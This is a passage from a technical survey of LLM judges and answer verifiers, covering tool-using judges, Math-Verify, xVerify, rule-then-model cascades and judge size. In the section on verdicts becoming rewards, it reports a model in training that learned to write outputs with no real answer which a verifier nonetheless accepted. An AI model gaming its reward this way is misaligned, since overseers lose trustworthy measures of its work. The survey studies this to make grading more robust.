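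The plain judges were right 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges, also OpenAI models, may have preferred the style of GPT-4's code. Reversing every verdict of the worst judge would have given about 74%, slightly better than the judges with the tool. The pairs therefore evidently contained a clue to which solution came from GPT-4, and the plain judges tended to pick the wrong solution because of it. Running the code overcame that bias, but because the plain judges were such a poor baseline, the resulting 72% is better described as 22 points above chance than as 30 or more points above the plain judges.

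The system has three steps. A model first decides which tools suit the responses (code execution, a mathematics checker or a web search for facts). Those tools then test each response, and the code interpreter can write its own test cases. Finally, a model reads the results and chooses a response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides.

Results on other tasks were mixed:

- On easy programming problems, where plain judges were already right over 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.
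- On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed, the judges with tools reached only about 56%, and a plain judge with a detailed prompt did better.
- On another set of 483 mathematics problems, tools raised the accuracy of that same judge from 88% to 93%.

Giving GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search, without the first and last steps, produced no notable improvement on any dataset. With one of the two prompts, it often failed to give its answer in the required format. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 errors on general chat and safety tasks and found that the system had used an unsuitable tool in nine of them. For instance, it fact-checked two answers to a harmful request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the refusal.

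### Training a judge to use code

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind ComplexIF, tried to teach these choices through training. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, they trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters to create TIR-Judge. The judge alternates between reasoning, writing Python code and reading the output until it gives a verdict.

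The training set has about 26,000 preference pairs, in which one response is known to be better. They cover mathematics, programming and instruction-following, where code is often useful, as well as general helpfulness and safety, where it usually isn't. The reward for each attempt is:

- 1 if the verdict is right, its format is correct, and the code ran without errors in at most three calls;
- 0.1 if the verdict is right but the format or the code fails these conditions;
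- 0 if the verdict is wrong.

On helpfulness and safety prompts, running any code counts as a format failure, so the judge also learns when to leave the tool alone.

One version, TIR-Judge-Distill, first learns from about 10,000 successful examples generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns without a teacher model. After a round of reinforcement learning, it makes several attempts at each prompt, and the researchers keep one that is correct and error-free, preferably the one with the fewest code calls. They then retrain the original model on these examples and repeat the process.

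The headline result is a gain over text-only reasoning judges of up to 6.4% when the judge scores each response separately (*pointwise*) and up to 7.7% when it compares two (*pairwise*). A comparison with the untrained model is more informative about the tool. These are pairwise accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter models:

| Judge | IFEval pairs | IFBench | Mathematics | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
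| Qwen3-8B | 58.4% | 61.3% | 80.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with code tool, untrained | 60.8% | 52.5% | 85.2% | 54.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 85.7% | 74.3% | 90.4% | 70.0% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 80.8% | 68.9% | 94.0% | 69.3% |

This is the same IFBench that Peng and colleagues used to test VerIF. Plain Qwen3-8B gets 61% when it has to choose between the responses, while the much larger QwQ-32B got 37% in their test. This supports the explanation that ties lowered the earlier scores.

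Without training, the tool improved results on mathematics but worsened them on IFBench and on CodeJudgeBench, a test of judging code. Larger models may need less training, since Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 75% to 84% on the IFEval pairs with the tool and no special training, although it did not improve on IFBench or CodeJudgeBench.

Training could have improved Qwen3 even without code, so the researchers also trained a version on the same data with the tool switched off. The version with code was better at reasoning and instruction-following, and the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety. On *RewardBench 2*, where the judge picks the best of several responses, TIR-Judge-Zero reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's average score. The Distill version beat Claude on instruction-following, 58% to 42%, but was far behind on factual accuracy, 64% to 83%. Python can count letters,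 but the judge needs knowledge or a search engine to check a date in a biography.

One printed example shows the advantage. The task is to write a letter entirely in capitals that uses "o" at least 40 times. TIR-Judge's program counts 58 in the first response and 60 in the second, finds lower-case letters in the second, and correctly picks the first. Plain Qwen3-8B counts 23 and 20, then prefers the second response on the grounds that it has more, which contradicts its own counts.

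But in another example, to check that a poem has at least 350 words, the judge retypes it into its program and gets a count of 321. Losing a few words in the retyping wouldn't change that verdict, but it could fail a poem of 352 words. As with NSVIF, the remedy is to give the program the original text.

A judge also does not need to write a new program for every response when the requirement is known in advance. IFEval's own programs determine the correct answers for the IFEval pairs, so running them would score 100% by definition, compared with 81–86% for the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge models. Judges that write code are more useful for requirements that nobody anticipated. Of the main designs compared in the table below, only these judges write the check after reading the response.

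| Design | Who writes the check | When it runs | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Developers, in advance | On the finished response | Tone, topic and quality |
| ComplexBench | Developers, in advance | After a model extracts the text | Its own extraction errors |
| VerIF | Qwen2.5-72B, in advance, with human review | On every response during training | How many requirements failed on each side |
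| AGENTIF | GPT-4o, in advance, with human review | After the condition check and any extraction | Violations of requirements that the condition check wrongly removed |
| ComplexIF, rubric items | Developers, as fixed detectors | On the final response, separately from the judge | Failures in earlier turns |
| NSVIF | A model, for each new instruction | Before a solver combines the verdicts | Its own misreading of the instruction |
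| Tool-using judge of Findeis and colleagues | A code interpreter, for each response | Before the final choice | Bugs that its test cases don't trigger |
| TIR-Judge | The judge, for each response | During the judge's reasoning | False facts that code can't test, and its own copying errors |

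## Grading answers against a known solution

Many benchmark questions have one correct answer, so a grader can compare the output with that reference answer instead of assessing the output on its own. Researchers call a program or model that makes the comparison a *verifier*. It has two steps. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the output, and *equivalence* decides whether that answer means the same as the reference. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, write the two steps as one function:

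E(q, r, a_ref) = ψ(ε(q, r), a_ref)

Here q is the question, r is the response, and a_ref is the reference answer. The extraction function ε picks the candidate answer in the response that best fits the question. The equivalence function ψ returns 1 if that candidate matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

Both steps can fail on a very easy question. Suppose the question is how likely a random draw from a bag of three red balls and three blue ones is to be red, and the reference answer is 1/2. One response reads "There are 6 balls and 3 are red, so the probability is 0.5." The extraction step has to return 0.5 rather than 6 or 3, and the equivalence step has to treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2. Other correct responses might end with 50%, "one half" or `\frac{1}{2}`, the same fraction in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics.

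### One answer in four forms

The simplest verifier extracts the answer with a regular expression and compares it with the reference character by character. For example, a pattern that matches whatever follows "The final answer is" finds nothing in a response that introduces its answer differently. Even when the verifier extracts the answer, all four forms fail because their characters differ from "1/2". Developers can add rules that rewrite `\frac{1}{2}` as 1/2, but every new form needs another rule.

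A symbolic checker compares values instead of characters. A common one is *Math-Verify*, a free library from Hugging Face. It looks for the answer using a series of regular expressions, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and gives later matches priority over earlier ones. It then converts the match into an expression in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It compares that expression with the reference in several ways, such as checking whether the two are numerically equal within a set tolerance or whether their difference simplifies to zero.

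Math-Verify should accept 0.5. It should also accept 50%, because it converts percentages to decimals, and the LaTeX fraction, provided it is between LaTeX delimiters such as dollar signs. "One half" will probably fail, since the documentation lists no conversion for number words. In "3 of the 6 balls are red, so the probability is one half", the library would probably extract the 6.

A model verifier reads the question, the reference and the response (or an answer already extracted from it) and decides whether the answer matches the reference. Developers can write equivalence rules into the verifier's prompt. For example, the prompt in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) includes 1/2 and 0.5 as a matching pair.

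| Final answer | Exact text match | Math-Verify | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fail | Pass | Should pass |
| 50% | Fail | Pass | Should pass |
| one half | Fail | Probably fail | Should pass |
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Fail | Pass, inside delimiters | Should pass |

A model can also use the question when comparing answers. If the question asks for an angle, 45° and π/4 are the same answer, but a checker that drops the degree sign compares 45 with about 0.785 and finds no match.

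### How much the choice of checker matters

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes what happened when the company replaced the maths checker on a public ranking of models. The old checker required each response to end in the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." It extracted nothing from responses that put the answer in a LaTeX box, couldn't parse "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

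Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models on 1,324 difficult problems. The average model received credit for 61 more problems, raising its score by 4.66 points. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because these models usually box their answers, and the old ranking had depended partly on whether a model ended with the expected sentence.

As with IFEval's loose scoring, higher scores alone don't prove that the new checker is more accurate. The claim of "highest accuracy" in Math-Verify's documentation is mistakenly based on a table that shows only that Math-Verify gives a higher score than two other checkers. The published examples suggest that most of the changes were real corrections, but human labels on a sample of changed verdicts would be better evidence.

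A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, includes an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers graded the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the answers and the most lenient 95.2%. Most of one configuration's failures came from spaces and punctuation. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, probably because it used a relative tolerance and an error of 1 is only 0.01% of 10,000.

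In Math-Verify, the order of the two answers matters. The interval (1, 2) passes as a response when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but the inequality fails as a response when the reference is the interval. Hugging Face did this deliberately, so that a model can't pass by repeating the inequality it was asked to solve. But a developer who swaps the two inputs by accident will get different verdicts and no error message.

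### Rule checkers reject right answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of verifier on the same responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets and collected two responses to each question, 8,000 in all, from models that answer briefly and models that reason at length. GPT-4o labelled whether each response matched the reference. Two people labelled 1,000 examples, 200 of them from a fifth dataset on general science, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (kappa = 0.93).

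They then tested three rule checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Precision and recall here describe pass verdicts. Precision was at least 98% for every checker on every dataset, so a pass was almost always correct. Recall was lower:

| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
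| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86% in maths, matches only the VERL checker, which mostly compares strings. The other two checkers average 92–93%. A developer who uses either of them should expect it to mark about 7% of correct maths answers as wrong, and a far larger share in science.

Recall was also lower when the evaluated model was stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to harder questions that only stronger models can solve and whose answers take more complicated forms. If so, rule checkers understate the lead of the best models.

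Several models then graded only the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, to test what a model could add. About 17% of these responses were right, so random guessing had a precision of 17%. (Gupta and Joshi cite a larger audit, of 226,000 rejected responses, in which 38.5% were right.) A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without special training recovered 59% of the right answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were right. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained for the task recovered 86%, with a precision of 90%.

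### When the verdicts become rewards

Huang and colleagues also used the verifiers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewarding each response that passed. In most runs, a model rechecked any response that Math-Verify rejected. The first two result columns are averages over six maths benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Source of rewards | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
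|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With an untrained 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3 | – | – |
| With General-Reasoner's 1.5B verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With the researchers' own 1.5B verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

Huang and colleagues made the verifier in the last row by fine-tuning the reasoning model two rows above it. On the labelled responses, it recovered 62% of wrongly rejected answers, compared with 49% before fine-tuning, but surprisingly it was a worse source of rewards. After about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's grades for the model being trained fell, because that model had learned to write outputs that contained no real answer but that the verifier accepted. The table gives the best saved version from each run, so it doesn't show the collapse that followed.

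A labelled set of ordinary responses can't reveal this weakness, because it contains few meaningless or manipulative answers. Huang and colleagues therefore tested verifiers on answers deliberately written to be one or the other. Some verifiers that write out their reasoning accepted many of them, up to 78% for one model and one type of answer. A version of xVerify that gives its verdict directly accepted at most about 1% of each main type. When this version supplied the rewards for training, they stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout. The training results come from single runs, so differences of a point or two between final scores could be chance. Where rewards did diverge from GPT-4o's grades, though, the gap was large and appeared on all three training sets.

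### General-Reasoner's 22.2% and 78.7%

The verifier in the fourth row of the table comes from *General-Reasoner*. To train models on many subjects, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 short-answer questions from the web, in fields such as physics, chemistry and finance. Rule checkers are unreliable on such answers. In one example, the rule checker rejected "4.9 N·m" when the reference was "4.9 J", although the answer was right because a joule is a newton-metre.

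Ma and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model as a verifier, using solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini's own verdicts on them. Gemini wrote eight solutions to each question. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer, reasons step by step, and then decides whether the two answers match. A separate step extracts the answer, so the verifier can't help if that step finds nothing.

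For the main comparison, Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct. The rule checker, based on Math-Verify, accepted 22.2% of them, and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%.

These figures measure agreement with Gemini, not accuracy. If Gemini wrongly accepted an answer, a checker that correctly rejected it loses credit. The trained verifier has an advantage because it learned from Gemini's verdicts and may have picked up some of Gemini's mistakes. The sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so the figures don't measure how often a checker passes wrong answers.

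Errors by Gemini can't explain most of the gap, though. Even if a fifth of the answers it accepted had been wrong, and the rule checker had rejected all of that fifth, the rule checker would have accepted only 22.2/80, or 28%, of the right answers.

The mix of answer types probably matters more. Rule checkers did worst on lists and text strings, and the gap was smaller in subjects like economics, where more of the answers are multiple-choice. Suppose a rule checker accepts 60% of correct numbers and 5% of correct lists or phrases. It would accept 21.5% of correct answers in a sample with 30% numbers (0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 5), and about 46% in a sample with 75% numbers.

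Those invented mixes come close to two real results. Math-Verify accepted 47% of right answers in Huang and colleagues' general-science test, which used questions from Ma and colleagues' dataset, compared with 22% in the other result. Huang and colleagues' responses came from a different model and GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the mix is only one possible reason for the difference. But neither figure is a fixed property of Math-Verify or should be applied to a maths benchmark, where its recall is around 93%.

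The large gap in agreement led to only small gains in training. Ma and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 120 steps with each verifier. The model trained with the model-based verifier scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, 0.4 points higher in maths, and 1.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of three of its 198 questions.

### xVerify: extraction and equivalence in one model

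General-Reasoner's verifier receives a short answer, while xVerify receives the whole response, finds the final answer and compares it with the known solution. This matters for reasoning models because their responses may contain several intermediate results and an answer that the model later abandons.

Chen and colleagues built their training data from 191,600 responses by 19 models to questions from 24 benchmarks. The questions are multiple choice, maths, short answer or classification. GPT-4o labelled each selected response twice, using different prompts. People then checked every label in the two test sets, but in the training set they checked only the harder maths problems and the cases where GPT-4o's two labels differed.

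The researchers also added altered copies of the data so that xVerify would train on more answer formats. They changed option letters to numerals, rewrote maths answers as equivalent expressions, and used over 1,000 different phrasings for the sentences that state the final answer. The final training set had 43,204 examples. They used it to fine-tune 14 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

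The first test set resembles the training data. The second, which Chen and colleagues call the generalisation set, uses seven benchmarks that xVerify hadn't seen and includes responses from four new models. The table shows accuracy:

| Verifier | Maths, first set | Maths, second set | All types, first set | All types, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.7% | 87.7% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
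| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 94.6% | 91.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| xVerify 14B | 96.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |

The maths columns are the fairer comparison with regular expressions and symbolic checking. Math-Verify isn't a tool for classification questions, and its F1 on them was zero because it accepted no right answers. It did little better on multiple choice, for which its documentation recommends a separate setting that extracts letters.

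Accuracy is less informative on the second set's maths questions, because the weakest checkers' scores imply that at least 78% of those responses were wrong. F1 separates the verifiers better. It is 64% for Math-Verify, 80% for the smallest xVerify model and 90% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

The close result against GPT-4o is harder to interpret because GPT-4o supplied the first labels. Any mistakes that the human checkers missed count in its favour and in favour of models trained on its labels. Its practical disadvantage is cost. Grading the 6,122 responses in the first test set cost $13.09, about a fifth of a cent each, and over 50% more when GPT-4o reasoned before answering.

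Huang and colleagues' independent test of rejected answers was less favorable to xVerify. A 3-billion-parameter version recovered 78% of the right answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and the smallest version recovered 62%. These are the answers on which a verifier most needs to improve on rules. Gupta and Joshi cite a result in which xVerify improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points when used to provide training rewards.

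### Rule first, model second

Rule checkers rarely pass a wrong answer but often reject right ones, so a grader can accept whatever the rule passes and send only its rejections to a model. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) uses such a *cascade* for research-level problems. The model's prompt includes the automatic checker's verdict that the answer is incorrect, which could make the model more likely to reject it.

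The error rates of a cascade follow from those of its parts. Let a be the rule's false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers that it passes) and b its false-fail rate (the share of right answers that it rejects). Let c and d be the model's false-pass and false-fail rates *on the answers that the rule rejected*. A wrong answer passes if the rule passes it, or if the rule rejects it and the model then accepts it. A right answer fails only if both reject it. So:

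false-pass rate = a + (1 − a) × c

false-fail rate = b × d

If a rule has a = 0.5% and b = 6.5%, and a model has c = 1% and d = 20%, the cascade's false-pass rate is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01, or about 1.5%, and its false-fail rate is 0.065 × 0.20, or 1.3%. The values of a and c are invented, but b and d are those of Math-Verify and General-Reasoner's verifier on DeepscaleR. Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 98.7% for the pair on that dataset, which matches the calculated false-fail rate.

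Now suppose there are 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. On all answers, the model alone has a false-fail rate of 3.5%, its measured value on DeepscaleR, and an assumed false-pass rate of 1%:

| Verifier | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Errors | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 0.5% | 6.5% | 41 | 0 |
| Model alone | 1.0% | 3.5% | 25 | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14 | 437 |

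The cascade's false-fail rate is about six times the 0.2% (0.065 × 0.035) calculated from the model's overall rate, because the answers that a rule rejects are unusually hard to match and the model also fails on many of them.

A cascade always has at least as many false passes as its rule. It is more accurate than the rule alone only if more than half of the rejections that the model overturns are right answers. Every model that Huang and colleagues tested met this condition, but whether a model meets it depends on how many answers are right to begin with. On a very hard benchmark, where few answers are right, the rule alone could be best. If only 100 of the 1,000 answers were right, for example, the same error rates would give 11 errors for the rule, about 13 for the model and 15 for the cascade.

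A cascade can also pass wrong answers because its language model is too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, in which a rule checker passed no wrong answers and a language model passed 33.6% of them. A cascade of the two, run on the same responses, would send every wrong answer to the model and so would also pass 33.6%. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar problem in an 8-billion-parameter judge, which gave credit for unfinished work that a strict symbolic checker rejected.

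The cascade beats the model alone if the rule is usually correct about the answers that it passes and the model would reject. This is typical with small models, which sometimes reject very simple matches. In Huang and colleagues' study, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted only 77% of right answers on DeepscaleR when it graded everything, but 97% passed when it graded only the answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

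But a strong model can grade complicated answers more accurately than a rule-based checker. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) studied answers such as matrices, equations and piecewise functions. They collected 200 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half accepted only by o3. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 168 of these cases, and o3 was right in 158 of those.

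The human labels also show that Math-Verify passed at least 83 wrong answers that o3 rejected. People found 93 of the 168 answers not equivalent to the reference, and o3 made only 10 errors. A cascade would never have sent those 83 answers to o3. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement, the sample doesn't show how common such false passes are. They can be very rare when the checker is strict and the answers have simple forms. In 997 responses from *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, GPT-5.5 rejected only one that the symbolic checker had passed.

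A developer can find out which case applies by also sending the model a random sample of the answers the rule passed and having a person settle the disagreements. If the model is usually right, it should grade those types of answer without the rule.

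## How capable the judge model must be

A grading pipeline can use a different model for each job, and some jobs are much harder than others. An extractor that writes code has to understand a reply's layout and produce a working program. A verifier has to recognise that two answers mean the same thing. A judge without a reference answer may have to work out the right answer. In one maths test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference answers was a more accurate grader than a 671-billion-parameter model without them.

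### Writing an extraction function

Wang and colleagues call Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct the "minimum viable model" for writing Meeseeks's extraction functions, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better. They consider the resources needed to run such models the main limitation of their method. Their pipeline needs 160 GB of GPU memory because it runs two 32-billion-parameter models, one to write the functions and one to judge. The models alone take up 128 GB at the common precision of two bytes per parameter.

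There is little evidence for this minimum. The main text of the 2025 preprint has no table of rejected models, no failure rates for smaller models and no accuracy figure for Claude. "Minimum viable" could mean that a 14-billion-parameter model was tested and often wrote broken functions, or that no model of that size was tested.

The claim is also about the models of early 2025. Meituan's guide to the benchmark still lists the same two Qwen models as its recommendation, or Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4 for users without a GPU. This recommendation is good evidence that these models work, but not that a newer, smaller model would fail.

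Results from related tasks suggest that training matters as much as size. The TIR-Judge experiment trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write short programs that check a text. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse on one instruction-following test when it could use code. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) used small models to judge code. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave its verdict in the required format on about 99% of inputs, while a general-purpose Qwen model did so on only about 44% and often kept writing until it reached the length limit. An extractor must keep to its format to be usable, even if it understands the reply well.

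A developer can test a small extractor more easily than a small judge, because people rarely disagree about where a report begins and ends. The test needs a few hundred saved replies in which someone has marked the text to extract. It should count crashes separately from wrong extractions, because a crash triggers the fallback and a wrong extraction doesn't.

Suppose model A's functions crash on 10% of replies and silently return the wrong text on 1%, while model B's crash on 2% and are silently wrong on 4%. If the fallback gets 80% of its cases right, the pipeline extracts the wrong text from 3% of replies with model A (1% + 10% × 0.2) and from 4.4% with model B. Model A is the better choice even though its functions fail almost twice as often.

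### Comparing an answer with a reference

For this role there are results for many sizes of model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CompassVerifier*, built a difficult test called VerifierBench and trained verifiers with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The figures are averages over maths, general reasoning, knowledge and science:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 |
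|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.4% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 73.3% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% |
| xVerify 0.5B | 79.8% | 70.0% |
| CompassVerifier 3B | 85.0% | 80.4% |
| CompassVerifier 7B | 87.5% | 83.4% |
| CompassVerifier 32B | 90.8% | 87.7% |

The three smallest general models appear too inaccurate to serve as verifiers. Roughly 63% of the test's responses are wrong or invalid, so a verifier that rejected every response would be about as accurate as Qwen2.5 32B.

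Training mattered far more than size. The smallest CompassVerifier beat GPT-4.1 by four points, and xVerify's half-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-4.1. Most of the gain came from ordinary training examples. Liu and colleagues also added rewritten formulas and examples based on known mistakes, but a 7-billion-parameter CompassVerifier reached 84.0% without them.

The untrained models had the most trouble with multi-part answers. On sequence answers, where the verifier must match every element, none of the models Liu and colleagues used for comparison had an F1 above 40%. General models also tended to miss responses that broke off early or repeated themselves.

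Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) assess small models much more favourably in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They had Qwen2.5 7B answer the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, then compared several graders' verdicts on its answers with those of Math-Verify, the rule-based checker. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which resembles Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two graders' average pass rate.

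Qwen3 1.7B reached a π of 0.97 when given the reference answers, even with its long reasoning mode off. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the references and only 0.72 without them. Because about half the answers were right, a π of 0.97 means the grader and Math-Verify agreed on roughly 98.5% of verdicts, and 0.72 means they agreed on roughly 86%.

Chandak and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two multiple-choice tests, and removed the options so that models had to write their own answers. Two people graded the answers against the reference answers. As a judge, Qwen3 4B agreed with one of them nearly as well as the other person did, and larger models such as Llama 4 Scout were within the range of human agreement.

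### Why the two pictures differ

Most of the contrast probably comes from how Liu and colleagues chose their test items. They started with over 1.3 million responses and had Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters grade them. If all three models agreed, the researchers usually discarded the response as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then graded the rest with several different prompts. People labelled the responses on which its verdicts conflicted, and many of those became the test items.

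The three Qwen models were therefore bound to score poorly, because when three graders disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, at most two can be right, so their average accuracy can't exceed 67%. They averaged 60%. The limit is approximate because Math-Verify also voted on some maths items and a response could be "invalid" as well as right or wrong. On science questions, the three models averaged 70%.

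An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose three models grade 1,000 responses. They agree on 900, and 99% of those shared verdicts are right. On the other 100, each model is right 60% of the time. Each model then grades 951 of the 1,000 responses correctly, or about 95%, but scores 60% on a test that contains only the disputed ones.

Results on VerifyBench, a separate test from another group, support this explanation. On its hard subset, Qwen2.5 32B scored 79% with a prompt by Liu and colleagues, only three points behind DeepSeek-V3, compared with 15 points behind on VerifierBench. However, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 65%, so small general models do seem poor at hard comparisons.

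The questions Chandak and colleagues used were also unusually easy to grade. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and made sense without the answer options, which removed more than half. The prompt they printed lets the grader think step by step by default, while Liu and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict.

A small general model is therefore a reasonable choice for short, unique answers. Formulas, sequences and answers in several parts need a trained verifier or a much larger model.

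Thakur and colleagues' *Judging the Judges* (2024), not to be confused with Soumik's paper of the same name, also tested judges that had reference answers. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, only the strongest judges came close to human ratings, while smaller ones could look stable yet give quite different scores. Chandak and colleagues likewise argue that answer matching became dependable only with the newest generation of models.

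Trained verifiers may work only with the prompt they were trained on. When switched to VerifyBench's prompt, xVerify and a verifier from Tencent failed to follow the instructions at all. CompassVerifier, which had been trained on many phrasings, lost only a few points. General models can be sensitive to the prompt too. The same change lowered Qwen2.5 72B's score from 78.5% to below 64%. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) raises the related problem of whether a trained judge remains useful for newer models and unfamiliar questions.

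### Must a judge be able to solve the task?

Without a reference answer, the judge has to assess correctness itself. If a question has exactly one right answer, a model that can find it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. A model may also be able to judge answers to problems it can't solve. For example, it may be unable to solve an equation but still able to check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation.

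When a task has many right answers, finding one may be easier than judging someone else's. Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two networks with different structures. A model can draw two with different numbers of connections, but proving that an arbitrary pair differs can be extremely hard. We therefore can't determine by logic alone whether a judge must be able to do the task.

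In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested the claim directly. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200. People labelled each response as right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% that received no clear verdict. Five of the six models then served as judges.

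Because each judge had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate those it had got right from those it had got wrong. These are the judges' kappas with the human labels when they graded one response at a time:

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Same, expert reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Same, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
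| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge in the table did little better than chance on questions it couldn't answer. Expert references restored most of the agreement, so the judges could follow the responses well enough but lacked the right answer. Even if these questions are harder, the poor grading wasn't mainly due to their responses being harder for anyone to grade.

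A model may also judge answers poorly even when it can answer the question itself. GPT-4o had a kappa of only 0.46 on the questions it had answered correctly. With expert references, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was a better judge than GPT-4o without them.

The human graders marked a response wrong if any part of it was wrong, which may have lowered the judges' agreement with them. All the judges date from 2024. Newer models can answer more of these questions, so they should fail as judges less often, but they will have the same problem on questions that are hard for them.

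A reference helps only if it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges together reached these kappas:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and approved by people | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited to contain a mistake | 0.21 |

When GPT-4o chose between two responses using its own wrong answers as references, its kappa fell to 0.16, from 0.30 with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in their part of MT-Bench had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. Having experts check a model's answers is a sensible compromise, because writing and verifying each question and answer from scratch took about an hour.

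### How small questions lower the requirement

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the judge in Meeseeks, can't do the benchmark's tasks reliably. In Wang and colleagues' results, it met every requirement in only 27.8% of its first attempts. Yet people found the pipeline it judges in 98.4% accurate, and it graded the responses of o3-mini, which met every requirement more than twice as often. This seems at first to contradict Krumdick and colleagues.

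Qwen's task as a judge in this pipeline is much less demanding than its task as an evaluated model. When evaluated, it met only 57% of the word-count requirements by the third attempt, but rules check those, so Qwen doesn't have to judge them. It mostly judges topic requirements, and it met 95% of those. Its own judgments contributed to that figure, so the 95% isn't independent evidence, but Qwen can plainly recognise that a comment is about takeaway coupons.

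The claim therefore holds better for single questions than for whole tasks. A judge doesn't need to be able to write 80 ten-character comments to recognise their topic, but for one ComplexBench question it does need to know about Special Drawing Rights to decide whether an application for them is sound and accurate. Splitting an instruction isolates the questions that require such knowledge, and a developer can then supply a reference answer or a stronger judge for those alone.

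### JudgeBench

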